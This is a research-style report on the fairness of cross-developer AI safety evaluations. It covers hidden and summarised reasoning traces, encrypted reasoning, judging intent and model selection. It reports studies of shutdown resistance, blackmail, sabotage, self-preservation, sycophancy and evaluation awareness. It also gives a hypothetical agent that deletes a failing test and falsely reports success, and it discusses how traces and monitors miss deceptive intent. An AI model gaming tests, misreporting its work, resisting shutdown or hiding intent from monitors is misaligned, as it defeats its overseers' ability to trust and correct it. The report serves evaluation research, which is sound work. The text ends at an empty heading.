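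Missing answers can hide an effect of reasoning on safety. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 18% of harmful prompts with thinking off. With thinking on, 22% of its finished answers are unsafe, but 18% of its replies stop before the answer. If the study counts these unfinished replies as safe, the unsafe rate is 0.82 × 22%, or about 18%, and reasoning seems to have no effect. Latif and colleagues avoided this by excluding missing answers and reporting how many there were. They also compared only the prompts a model had answered in both modes, which raised the difference between modes for Qwen3-4B from 2.5 to 3.2 points.

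**Earlier reasoning can disappear between turns.** An agent may reason, call a tool and reason again once it has the result. Each new request has to include the conversation so far. If the scaffold sends back the tool calls and visible replies but not the reasoning, the model has to reconstruct its plan.

This is the source of the 23-point difference between API formats on tau-bench mentioned earlier. *Interleaved Thinking Unlocks Reliable MiniMax-M2 Agentic Capability* (MiniMax, 2025) describes a more specific comparison. MiniMax ran its open-weight model M2 on Tau², the successor to tau-bench, with the model's earlier reasoning kept and with it removed.

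| Test of MiniMax-M2 | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² (customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

The usual Chat Completions format has no place for earlier reasoning. MiniMax's API uses a version of the format that adds a field for it, so a researcher can use Chat Completions and still keep the reasoning, as long as the scaffold includes that field.

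MiniMax measured these differences itself, gives no error margins, and recommends its own API as the remedy. However, the direction is the same on all five tests, and the mechanism is plausible. The 23-point difference is the largest of the five, so it is a poor guide to how many points a typical study would lose.

Nobody has published a similar test for deception or cheating. An agent without its earlier reasoning might lose its reasons for rejecting a harmful action, or lose track of a deceptive plan. This could skew comparisons, because many scaffolds keep Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic's format supports, but drop other models' reasoning.

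### How should a study match the models?

The easiest method is to match labels, such as "thinking" with "thinking" or "high" with "high". This at least avoids comparing a model that reasons with one that does not. It works best within one model family, where a label means roughly the same thing for each model. Across developers, using the same label does not ensure that the models do the same amount of reasoning.

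Researchers can address that difference by matching the number of tokens the models use. This is often possible even when the trace is hidden, because services usually report how many tokens a reply used. But setting the same limit for every model can prevent one that needs more tokens from performing well. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested Qwen-3.8-Flash in a game where teams must defuse a simulated bomb. The teams succeeded in 20.4% of games with thinking off, 30.6% with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no limit. With the limit, the model ran out of time less often than with thinking off, but it took slightly more wrong actions. A tight limit might likewise make an agent in a behavioural study act more without making it more careful.

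Equal token counts are also a questionable goal. Developers split text into tokens differently, and some models need fewer tokens to reach the same conclusion. If one model misbehaves less because it usually thinks for longer, matching token counts removes part of what the study set out to measure. Token matching is better suited to studying how models behave at equal cost.

Recommended settings are a better basis for the main comparison, for the same reasons as with sampling. But a hybrid model may have a recommended configuration for each mode, and its host may choose between them. The study should name the mode, even when it uses the default.

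Reporting results for every mode removes the need to choose one. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026), which studies hybrid models that handle images, defines one rate for unsafe replies to harmful requests and another for refusals of harmless requests, with both measured separately for each mode. Both rates are useful because a mode that refuses everything would do well on the first and badly on the second.

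The results can then show whether a ranking depends on the mode. Suppose a proprietary model gave harmful answers to 36% of the WildJailbreak prompts. It would look safer than Qwen3-32B with thinking on (41.5%) but less safe than Qwen3-32B with thinking off (30.9%). If a study reported only one of the Qwen3-32B figures, its ranking would depend on which one it reported.

Running every effort level of every model would be expensive, and the extra levels may add little. A reasonable compromise is to run each model at its recommended setting, then rerun the hybrid models in their other mode on a random sample of the prompts. If the sample results suggest that the models' ranking could change, the study needs to run the hybrids on the full prompt set in both modes.

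## How can hidden and visible reasoning be compared?

Outside researchers cannot compare hidden and visible reasoning on equal terms, so a ranking of models from several developers should rest on what the models did and told the user. The main American developers of proprietary models withhold the reasoning trace and provide at most a summary, while anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the whole trace. In one 2026 experiment, 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's original traces clearly showed that the model suspected it was being tested, compared with 2.6% of the summarised versions.

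### What each developer reveals

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting in its API returns the raw trace, the text the model itself wrote. Users can request a summary written by a different model. Since Claude Opus 4.7, the API has returned an empty field by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and sends a summary only on request. Google does the same for the models covered in its guide *Gemini thinking*, which does not yet include Gemini 4. SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* describes summaries for Grok 4.7.

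Three Chinese developers return the reasoning as ordinary text, as DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the documentation for Moonshot's Kimi and Qwen's *Thinking* all describe.

| Developer and models | Date of documentation | Most that a user can read | What the scaffold sends back after a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, current Claude models | 30 November 2026 | Summary | Encrypted trace |
| OpenAI, reasoning models | 22 November 2026 | Summary | Encrypted trace |
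| SpaceXSI, Grok 4.7 | 23 November 2026 | Summary | Encrypted trace |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 to 3.8 | September 2026 | Summary | Encrypted trace |
| DeepSeek, V4 | August 2026 | Trace as text | The same text |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 December 2026 | Trace as text | The same text |
| Alibaba, Qwen | April 2026 | Trace as text | The same text |

A service could shorten a model's reasoning text before sending it, so only researchers who run the weights themselves can be sure of seeing all of it. With Qwen, the API format also matters, because Chat Completions returns "reasoning content" while Responses returns something labelled a "reasoning summary".

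A developer can withhold a model's weights and still show its reasoning, as Alibaba Cloud does by returning reasoning as text for the proprietary Qwen3-Max. Alibaba is the only Chinese developer among those whose proprietary models are covered here, and the American developers all hide their models' reasoning. A bias in trace-based scores could therefore look like a difference between countries, even in a study of only proprietary models.

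Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning trace, but Anthropic introduced summaries with Claude 4 in 2025. It said at launch that only about 5% of traces needed summarising, because most were short enough to show in full. Transcripts from that period may therefore mix full and summarised traces. A researcher who now switches an old test to a newer Claude model without changing anything else will give the judge an empty reasoning field. The judge may then report that the model never mentions being tested.

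Even the summaries have gaps. Anthropic sometimes replaces part of the reasoning with an unreadable block for safety reasons, and those parts may be the most important ones for a safety study. Google may return no summary if the model reasoned only briefly. For Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models with summarised reasoning, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest, so a remark about testing is probably more likely to be included if it comes near the start of the trace.

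### How encrypted reasoning works

An agent works better if it can use its earlier reasoning after each tool call, as MiniMax's tests showed. Developers who hide the reasoning make this possible by encrypting it:

1. The model reasons and calls a tool.
2. The developer's server encrypts the trace and returns it with the tool call.
3. The scaffold runs the tool, then sends the result and the unchanged encrypted block to the server.
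4. The server decrypts the block and puts the reasoning back into the model's context.

*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a 2026 blog post by a cryptographer, explains why developers send customers the reasoning in encrypted form. Servers do not always store a conversation between requests, and some customers do not want them to, so the customer's software has to resend the whole conversation each time. Encryption lets the software resend the reasoning without being able to read or alter it. The encrypted block gets longer when the model reasons more, so researchers can see roughly how much a model reasoned but not what it wrote.

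This system can cause problems for scaffolds that shorten old tool results or rewrite earlier messages to save space. With newer Claude models, the next request after such an edit may fail. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI instead removes any reasoning that came after the edited text. The request still succeeds and the removal is only recorded in the response, so a researcher could easily miss it. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can edit the history and keep the reasoning. The same scaffold could therefore preserve earlier reasoning for one agent but not for another.

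Encryption also rules out some experiments. For example, researchers cannot cut an encrypted trace short to see whether the answer changes, as Jose did with QwQ's readable traces.

### Why developers hide reasoning

Anthropic says its summaries help prevent misuse. OpenAI describes some of its rules for removing encrypted reasoning as safeguards against distillation, which means training one model on another's output. A competitor could train its own model on raw traces so that it reasons in a similar way. DeepSeek, by contrast, told users of its 2025 reasoning model that they could "view, display, and distill" the trace.

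Traces may also contain material that developers do not want users to see. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that a trace can include things that training discourages in the final answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

Asking a model to write its reasoning in the visible reply is an unreliable alternative. Some Claude models may refuse such a request, and Anthropic's API then gives "reasoning_extraction" as the reason. If a behavioural test tells every model to think aloud before attempting a harmful task, a careless grader could mistake this refusal for a refusal to do the task. Researchers can avoid this error by checking the reason code.

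### Actions, answers and traces

A behavioural study can measure a model's actions, final answer and reasoning trace. Suppose an agent asked to repair a program deletes a failing test, then tells the user that the program works. The deletion is an action, and the false report is part of the final answer. If the agent also wrote "I'll delete the test and hope nobody checks", that sentence is in the trace.

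Researchers can observe an agent's actions and final answer in the same way for every model, because the scaffold can log every tool call and every service returns the answer. But the developer's policy determines what the judge sees of the reasoning trace. Filters and faulty endpoints can also change what the agent does or says.

Comments that an agent writes between tool calls are harder to classify. Several newer Claude models write short progress updates for the person watching. Anthropic's API returns these updates in the same kind of block as the reasoning, which is empty by default. If an open-weight agent writes similar comments as ordinary text, a judge can read that agent's comments but not Claude's, so a false statement halfway through a task would count against only the open-weight agent.

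Researchers can request Claude's progress updates separately through a test feature, but they receive only a summary of each one. Otherwise, they can leave out these updates for every model and judge only the tool calls and the final answer.

### What summaries do to a score

In a hypothetical study of two models, 40% of each model's raw traces include a mention of being tested. The judge reads the open-weight model's full traces but only summaries of the proprietary model's traces, and the summaries preserve half of the mentions.

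| Model | Mentions in raw traces | Share preserved | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Proprietary | 40% | 50% | 20% |

The study finds a gap of 20 points between two models that behave the same. If m is the rate in the raw traces and k is the share of those traces whose summaries still contain a mention, the measured rate is

m × k.

This assumes that summaries never add a mention of testing that was absent from the raw trace. If k is 50%, the proprietary model would score higher than the open-weight model only if it mentioned testing in more than 80% of its raw traces.

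*Value Leakage* (2026) compares raw and summarised traces from Claude Opus 4.8 in a task called Donation Bet. Claude Sonnet 5 scored each trace from 1 to 7 for signs that Opus suspected a test, and scores of 4 or more counted as clear signs.

| Claude Opus 4.8 | Raw traces | Summarised traces | Summarised rate as a share of raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear signs | 5.1% | 2.6% | 51% |
| Weak signs | 53% | 29% | 55% |

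Differences of this size could easily mislead researchers. Suppose an open-weight model's raw traces showed weak signs as often as Opus 4.8's raw traces did, but researchers had only summaries from Opus. With about 60 traces from each model, a study would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For clear signs, it would need about 920 traces from each to have the same chance.

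The *Value Leakage* figures apply to one model and one task, so researchers should not use them to double the rates of all models with summaries. Another developer's summaries may preserve more or less. The share preserved also depends on how often a trace repeats the point. If a summary keeps each mention independently with a probability of 30%, it has a 30% chance of keeping a point mentioned once, but an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of keeping at least one of five mentions. Summaries would therefore hide suspicions mentioned once more often than those mentioned repeatedly.

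Summaries may make a model's reasoning seem more readable than it is. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found Claude's traces more legible than those of R1 and QwQ, though the R1 result may reflect a faulty deployment. The comparison is fair for a model such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, which returned its full trace. With later models, a summary could be easy to read even if the original trace was not.

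### How traces change judgements of intent

A false statement is usually deceptive only if the model knew it was false or meant to mislead. Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, define strategic deception as intentional misinformation in which a model's reasoning contradicts its output. They argue that visible reasoning lets researchers study such deception separately from hallucination, in which a model states something false by mistake. Under this definition, a judge who cannot see the reasoning cannot establish that a model was deceptive.

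Whether a visible trace makes a model look better or worse depends on the scoring rule. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, a model

- lies deliberately in 10,
- makes a false statement by mistake in 10,
- plans to deceive in 5 but then tells the truth,
- and is honest throughout the other 75.

Suppose that the traces always reveal the model's intention and the final answers never do.

| What counts as deception | Trace visible | Trace hidden |
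|---|---|---|
| Every false statement | 20% | 20% |
| Every false statement, unless the trace shows a mistake | 10% | 20% |
| A false statement, if the trace shows intent | 10% | 0% |
| Any plan to deceive, even if the model drops it | 15% | 0% |

Only the rule that ignores the trace gives the same result in both columns. If the judge gives a model the benefit of the doubt, hidden reasoning makes it look more honest. If the judge assumes that false statements are deliberate, hidden reasoning makes it look less honest, because there is no trace to show that a false statement was a mistake. A study that doesn't specify how to judge a model without a trace could therefore be biased either way, and the judge might even apply different rules to different models.

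Summaries fall between these two cases. A summary that reports the model's plan but leaves out its doubts could make a mistake look deliberate, and one that softens a bluntly worded plan could hide a lie.

### How studies have handled the problem

Some researchers have studied only models whose full reasoning traces are available. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), a study of whether reasoning models leak private information, tested only open models, partly because many proprietary APIs do not return raw traces. This choice also ruled out undisclosed changes by a developer to the prompts or replies.

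*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measured how often six open-weight models mentioned being tested. The researchers collected 3,000 outputs from each model on prompts from MASK, an honesty test. A judge scored each output from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (the model changed its strategy because it suspected a test).

| Model | Any sign of awareness (1–3) | Explicit awareness or a changed strategy (2–3) |
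|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% | 0.1% |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Nemotron3-49B | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The share of outputs with any sign of awareness of being tested was about 36 times as high for Olmo3-32B as for Nemotron3-49B. Differences between models can therefore be much larger than the twofold difference that summaries produced for Opus 4.8. But the two studies used different prompts and scales, so the 53% and 6.1% figures don't show that Claude suspects tests more often than Olmo.

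With open models, researchers can also study where a behaviour comes from. Olmo's developer publishes copies of the model from different stages of training. The same study found some sign of awareness in 0.5% of outputs from the 7B base model and 3.7% after fine-tuning on example conversations. Outsiders could not make this comparison for Claude or GPT, even with raw traces from the final model.

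Another approach is to switch reasoning off for every model. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), which measured how well models prove software correct, switched it off for three open models. The seven proprietary models it tested returned no reasoning at their default settings, and the researchers treated them as running with reasoning off.

But a model can reason without returning any of its reasoning. One of the seven was the preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. According to Google's September documentation, it thinks at a high level by default, while the API returns only the final answer. If this default already applied when the researchers ran their tests, they compared open models that could not reason to at least one proprietary model that could. They could have detected the problem by checking the number of thinking tokens, which Google reports with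 each reply.

Evaluators can no longer switch off reasoning in some leading models. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 always reason or reject requests to stop. For models that can run without reasoning, results with reasoning off apply only to that mode.

*Value Leakage* scored raw and summarised traces from the same model, which is the most informative approach but requires access that Anthropic's public API does not offer. The paper's raw-trace figure for Opus 4.8 could be compared with an open-weight model's, provided that both models did the same task and were scored by the same judge.

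### Which remedies work?

Cross-developer rankings are best based only on actions and final answers. This works well for blackmail or cheating, where evaluators can see in the tool log that the agent sent the threat or edited the test file. It works less well for deception, because an action or a false statement may not reveal whether the model knew the truth.

Questioning the model again in a new conversation can supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose a model tells a customer that a product is safe. The researcher can give the model the same facts in a new conversation and ask neutrally whether the product is safe. If the model reliably answers that it is unsafe, the original statement was probably not a simple mistake. This test works equally well whether the reasoning is hidden or visible, although rewording a question can also change the answer.

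If a study needs a judge to read whole transcripts, it should hide every reasoning trace from that judge, including summaries, so that the judge sees the same kinds of evidence for all models. Reasoning can still appear in the visible text. Some hybrid models write out their reasoning in the answer when thinking is off, and a faulty endpoint might put the trace in the same field as the reply. Researchers should remove misplaced traces before the judge sees the transcripts, but keep any reasoning that the model included in its answer, because a user would see it too.

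Researchers can measure how much the traces influence the judge by scoring the open-weight models' runs twice, once with the traces and once without. If the deception rate is 30% with traces and 22% without, access to the traces adds 8 percentage points for those models. That would be reason to distrust a similar gap between them and a proprietary model whose traces the judge could not see. Researchers cannot use the 8 points to correct the proprietary model's score, because its traces might have made it look more honest.

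A study can report trace results only for models with full traces. This keeps information that would be lost by comparing actions alone, and it allows some comparisons across developers, for example between Olmo, Gemma and Qwen. These results should be in a separate table, since readers could take a blank or a zero beside Claude or GPT to mean that researchers looked for bad intentions and found none.

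Getting raw traces from developers would be the most direct solution to the access problem. In 2025, Anthropic told customers who needed Claude 4's full reasoning to contact its sales team, and said it would grant access only in rare cases. Its current guide does not repeat this offer. A developer can also refuse researchers it does not trust or attach conditions to publication, so this approach is more realistic for a few large evaluations than for routine use.

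If developers refuse, researchers can have another model summarise the open-weight traces and compare those summaries with the developers' own. This should make the comparison less uneven, but the summariser and its instructions will differ from the developer's. Repeating the comparison with several summarisers would show how much the result depends on the summariser. If the ranking changes with the summariser, the summaries cannot support a ranking.

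### A readable trace may not state the real reasons

Even with raw traces from every model, a comparison could still be unfair, because a trace may omit something that influenced the answer. *Value Leakage* reports that a model's own values can silently shape its answers. If such an influence is missing from the trace, a judge can miss it even after reading the whole trace.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that incomplete traces can still be useful for safety. A monitor that catches some dangerous plans is better than no monitor. Incomplete traces are a bigger problem when comparing models, because a ranking can be wrong if one model states its motives more often than another.

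The earlier formula can include this. Let b be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, d the share of those runs in which the raw trace mentions the suspicion, and k the share of those mentions that remain visible to the judge. The measured rate is

b × d × k.

Suppose two models each suspect a test in half of their runs, and the judge can read both raw traces, so k is 100% for both. If one model mentions its suspicion in 80% of those runs and the other in 40%, the measured rates are 40% and 20%, the same false gap as in the example with summaries. Raw access removes the error from k, but researchers usually do not know d, so a low rate of mentions is weak evidence that a model rarely suspects it is being tested.

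## Which major 2025 studies left out Chinese models, and why?

At least two major 2025 studies that compared several developers' models tested no Chinese ones: a joint exercise by OpenAI and Anthropic, and a study of how models handle conflicting values. In the joint exercise, the two companies agreed to test each other's models. The study of conflicting values lists its models without explaining the choice. News coverage of two other major 2025 studies names only American developers.

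### Eight studies from 2025

Palisade Research tested how models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic respond to being shut down, according to Clark's *Import AI 414*. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* names only American developers' models in its account of OpenAI and Apollo Research's study of covert actions. Anthropic's June 2025 study of 16 models did include a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, according to Nolan's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025).

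*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, October 2025) compared twelve models on questions that set one value against another. In the same month, Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which an AI agent questions a model over many turns. In December it released Bloom, which generates many scenarios to measure a single behaviour. Anthropic published results for both tools.

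| 2025 | Study | Developers tested | Chinese models | Open-weight models | Stated basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Palisade, shutdown | Google, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic (as reported) | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| June | Anthropic, 16 models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and others (as reported) | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1, possibly others | None reported |
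| August | OpenAI–Anthropic exercise | OpenAI, Anthropic | None | None | The two companies tested each other |
| September | OpenAI and Apollo, covert actions | OpenAI; coverage also mentions Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta models | None reported | Llama mentioned | None reported |
| September | CAISI, DeepSeek evaluation | DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | The DeepSeek models and gpt-oss | The study was about DeepSeek |
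| October | Petri | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Moonshot, possibly others | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2, possibly others | "Frontier models" |
| October | Zhang and colleagues | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI | None | None | "Frontier" models from major providers |
| December | Bloom | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot | DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 Thinking | "Frontier models" |

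(Anthropic gives totals of 14 models for Petri and 16 for Bloom, but the descriptions of its charts mention 13 and 17.)

Every Chinese model named in the table is open-weight. A study with no Chinese models therefore often has no open-weight models either, and including the usual Chinese models means dealing with all the serving problems of open-weight models.

Three of the four studies that included Chinese models were Anthropic's own, so the company had no general rule against testing them. Zhang was in Anthropic's fellowship programme and two co-authors worked at the company, yet their paper left out Chinese models in the same month that Petri included one. The choice seems to have varied from study to study.

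### The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company also compared the results with those of its own models, so the exercise covered six models. GPT-5 came out in early August, too late for the tests but before the companies published their findings on 27 August.

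The companies had set out to check each other, and this design excluded every other developer, including Google, Meta and xAI. The lack of Chinese models is therefore weak evidence of either company's view of them. The companies needed each other's cooperation to relax the safeguards around their proprietary models, but either could have downloaded DeepSeek-R1 and run the same tests without permission, so lack of access does not explain the omission of open-weight models.

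Such an arrangement depends on continued cooperation. The news report *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* describes temporary API access with relaxed filters. Anthropic later revoked that access in a dispute over its terms of use. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests.

OpenAI said it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because it had different access to the two companies' models and knew its own far better. It also considered sweeping claims inappropriate.

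One of its tests measures whether a model keeps following its system message when a user tries to talk it out of doing so. Human testers wrote the user messages while attacking particular models, and OpenAI then sent the same messages to the others, which can bias the test against the models originally attacked. Suppose two models each give in to 10% of all possible attacks and their weaknesses are unrelated. If the testers keep only attacks that worked on the first model, it will fail all of them, while the second will fail about 10%. The real bias was probably much smaller, because the testers had not attacked all of OpenAI's models and developers fix known weaknesses. Still, it could have contributed to the Claude models' slight lead over o3 on this test.

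Anthropic's tests could have been unfair to OpenAI's models in other ways. A third-party summary of Anthropic's report lists three:

- Most of the tests used text-based scaffolds that did not follow OpenAI's recommendations for its API, which may have put its reasoning models at a disadvantage.
- Some tests relied on prefill, in which the tester writes the start of the model's reply. OpenAI's API does not offer this to outsiders.
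- Claude models did much of the summarising and scoring.

Tooling also determined which OpenAI models were tested. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic left out o3-pro because it did not work with the API that Anthropic's testing software handled best. Developers rarely state a practical reason like this for leaving out a specific model. An incompatible API could easily keep a Chinese model out of a study too, although most hosts of open-weight models accept the common Chat Completions format.

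Neither company's models did consistently better. In Anthropic's tests, o3 behaved better overall than Claude Opus 4, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than the Claude models to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or planning terrorist attacks. A study of o3 alone could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about OpenAI from a study of GPT-4.1 alone.

The scoring rule mattered too. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements. Claude would look better if a study counted only false statements, and worse if it also penalised refusals. In a sabotage test, the Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's, mainly because they were more skilled as agents, according to the summary. When the results were adjusted for general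 ability, o4-mini was relatively effective at sabotage.

### Twelve models from four developers

Zhang and colleagues tested five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to find gaps and contradictions in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave.

The study started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". Three models then used random pairs of these values to write more than 410,000 user requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs.

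Claude Opus 4 then wrote a scale for each request and used it to score every reply from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The disagreement on a request is

D = the larger of SD₁ and SD₂,

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores for the two values. Zhang and colleagues treated a D of 1.5 or more as high disagreement.

This measure depends directly on which models are in the study. Suppose that all twelve models score 5 on both values, so D is 0 and the request counts as one on which the models agree. If the study had also included three Chinese models that scored 1 on one of the values, D would have been

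4 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 1.6,

because a fifth of the models would differ from the rest by 4 points. The request would then have counted as high disagreement. Adding just one such Chinese model would have raised D only to about 1.1, so the study would still have missed the difference. Political questions are a likely place for such cases, since CAISI found that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated Chinese government narratives more often than American models did.

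But adding DeepSeek or Qwen to the paper's wider comparison would not change its main finding, which comes from the five OpenAI models. Zhang and colleagues checked these models against OpenAI's specification. Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro voted on each reply, so o3 helped judge its own. Where the five models disagreed least, the judges found all five replies problematic on 0.7% of requests. Where the models disagreed most, the figure was 9.7%. This suggests that disagreement can help locate faults in OpenAI's specification.

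The methods section lists the twelve models but does not explain why these four developers were chosen. In a summary of the paper, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their values came from Claude conversations and that they relied mainly on Claude models as judges. They do not list the choice of developers as a limitation there.

A focus on the most capable models cannot fully explain the selection. The twelve models included Claude 3 Opus, which dates from early 2024, and GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and cheaper model. DeepSeek-R1 was newer than Claude 3 Opus and stronger at reasoning than both. The focus on specifications explains why OpenAI models were included, because the researchers considered OpenAI's specification the only detailed public one. It does not explain why they included Gemini and Grok but no Chinese model.

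Convenience is a more likely explanation, though this is only an inference. All twelve models were available from their developers as ready-to-use services, so the researchers did not have to choose a host or check its set-up. They also avoided the provider faults that affect open-weight models.

Some confounds remain, however. Claude Opus 4 refused far more biology requests than Claude Sonnet 4, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a filter that Anthropic placed around Opus. The filter even blocked a request for a synthetic biology study plan. So part of the measured difference in "character" between two models from the same developer came from software outside the models.

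### Sorting the reasons

Some possible reasons for leaving out a model come from the studies themselves. Others come from evaluators' general descriptions of their work, and the rest are guesses based on which models the studies included.

| Possible reason | Evidence | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies agreed to test each other | Stated by OpenAI | The absence of all other developers from the joint exercise |
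| A model does not work with the evaluator's software | Stated by Anthropic, about o3-pro | The absence of that model |
| The developer's own API offers weaker data security | Documented by Epoch AI | Some omissions from tests with private questions |
| Finding a reliable host takes time and money | Documented by Epoch AI | Omissions by small teams or soon after a model's release |
| The study covers only the most capable models | Inferred | Little in the case of Zhang and colleagues |
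| The researchers used services they already had | Inferred | Possibly the choice of Zhang and colleagues |

The data security concern applies to private test questions, which lose their value if they leak into a model's training data. It applies less to Zhang and colleagues, who published their requests anyway.

Avoiding the developer's API takes time and money. Epoch AI says it has to try several third-party APIs until one reproduces a model's known scores, and that this is one of the main reasons evaluations of open models take so long. It says the difficulty of getting reliable access particularly slows academics and hobbyists. The work can be even harder for a behavioural study, because a new deception test has no known score to reproduce. Epoch AI still tested GLM, Kimi and Qwen models, however, and the expense and delay are a weak excuse for a large laboratory.

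A study can explain its selection in a sentence. *Leaky Thoughts*, for example, explained why it left out proprietary models, so readers could tell that the omission followed from the research question. Without such an explanation, readers cannot tell whether the researchers tried a Chinese model and had technical trouble, considered it irrelevant or never thought of it.

### What omission does to claims about "frontier models"

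"Frontier model" usually means one of the most capable models available, but researchers use the term loosely. Zhang and colleagues applied it to all twelve of their models, including GPT-4.1 mini. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, call all 16 of their models frontier models but highlight "the frontier model from each family" in a chart. Researchers can also leave out which models were tested when they describe someone else's study. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a later shutdown study as covering thirteen "leading models" but names only three, all American.

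How much an omission matters depends on the claim. Untested models cannot overturn a claim that some frontier models deceive users, because one clear case is enough to support it. But a single untested model could disprove a claim about all frontier models. Zhang and colleagues found that every model they tested refused more often when a request involved a risk of child grooming. They conclude in their summary that protecting minors is a priority regardless of how different providers align their models.

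That conclusion may well be true of Chinese developers too, but the evidence comes from four American companies. Models from one company often share training data and methods, so the twelve models are closer to four independent observations than to twelve. Even if those four companies were a random sample of developers, the share of developers whose models show the pattern could be as low as

0.05^(1/4) ≈ 47%

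at the usual 95% confidence level. They were not a random sample, so even this lower limit does not strictly apply.

Leaving out models can also change an average. Suppose twelve tested models cheat in 20% of tasks on average, and four Chinese models were not tested. The average for all 16 could be anywhere from 15%, if the Chinese models never cheated, to 40%, if they always did. More runs of the original twelve would not narrow this range.

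A claim that one model is the safest applies only to the models in the comparison. In Petri's first results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's. Anthropic called it the lowest-risk frontier model, but its announcement mentions only one Chinese model, Kimi K2, and a DeepSeek or Qwen model might have scored lower.

Including a Chinese model can also correct a reader's assumptions. Kimi K2 scored between about 0.42 and 0.44 for misaligned behaviour, in the same narrow range as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reader who has seen only CAISI's DeepSeek results might expect a Chinese open-weight model to do much worse than these proprietary American ones. Anthropic's announcement says that all tests ran over a public API, but this doesn't establish who hosted Kimi K2 or how well they hosted it.

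### Why one Chinese model is not enough

Bloom tested two Chinese models, and they behaved very differently. Its sycophancy test measured how often a model encouraged a user's delusions, such as a belief in telepathic contact with a pet. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, played the user and scored each conversation out of 10. The table gives the share that scored 7 or more, based on three sets of 100 conversations per behaviour.

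| Model | Delusional sycophancy | Sabotage when instructed | Self-preservation | Favouring itself as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 43% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2% | 42–74% | 42–74% | 42–74% |
| Grok 4 | 43–70% | 43–70% | 43–70% | 43–70% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70–91% | 70–91% | 70–91% | 70–91% |

(Where Anthropic's description of the chart gives only a range across several behaviours, the table repeats that range.)

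Of the two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3 scored at least 68 points higher on sycophancy than Kimi K2 Thinking. A study that included only one of them might have concluded that Chinese models readily encourage delusions or that they almost never do, depending on which model it used. Some non-Chinese models also had high rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 88% on sycophancy and 87% on self-preservation, and Claude Opus 4.1, which did the scoring, reached 85% on self-preservation.

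Some of the gap between Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3 in the sycophancy test may exist because Kimi reasoned and DeepSeek did not. Gupta and colleagues allowed no reasoning effort in the test, but Kimi is built to reason and may have done so anyway. They also report that a high level of reasoning notably changes sycophancy results.

Another concern is that every stage used a Claude model. In a check on 40 transcripts, Claude Opus 4.1's scores matched human scores more closely than those of ten other judge models (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean the same order). But Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions using the mistakes of Claude models, which they think partly explains the result. The check does not establish whether the judge scores Claude, Kimi and DeepSeek by the same standard.

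### Coverage in 2026

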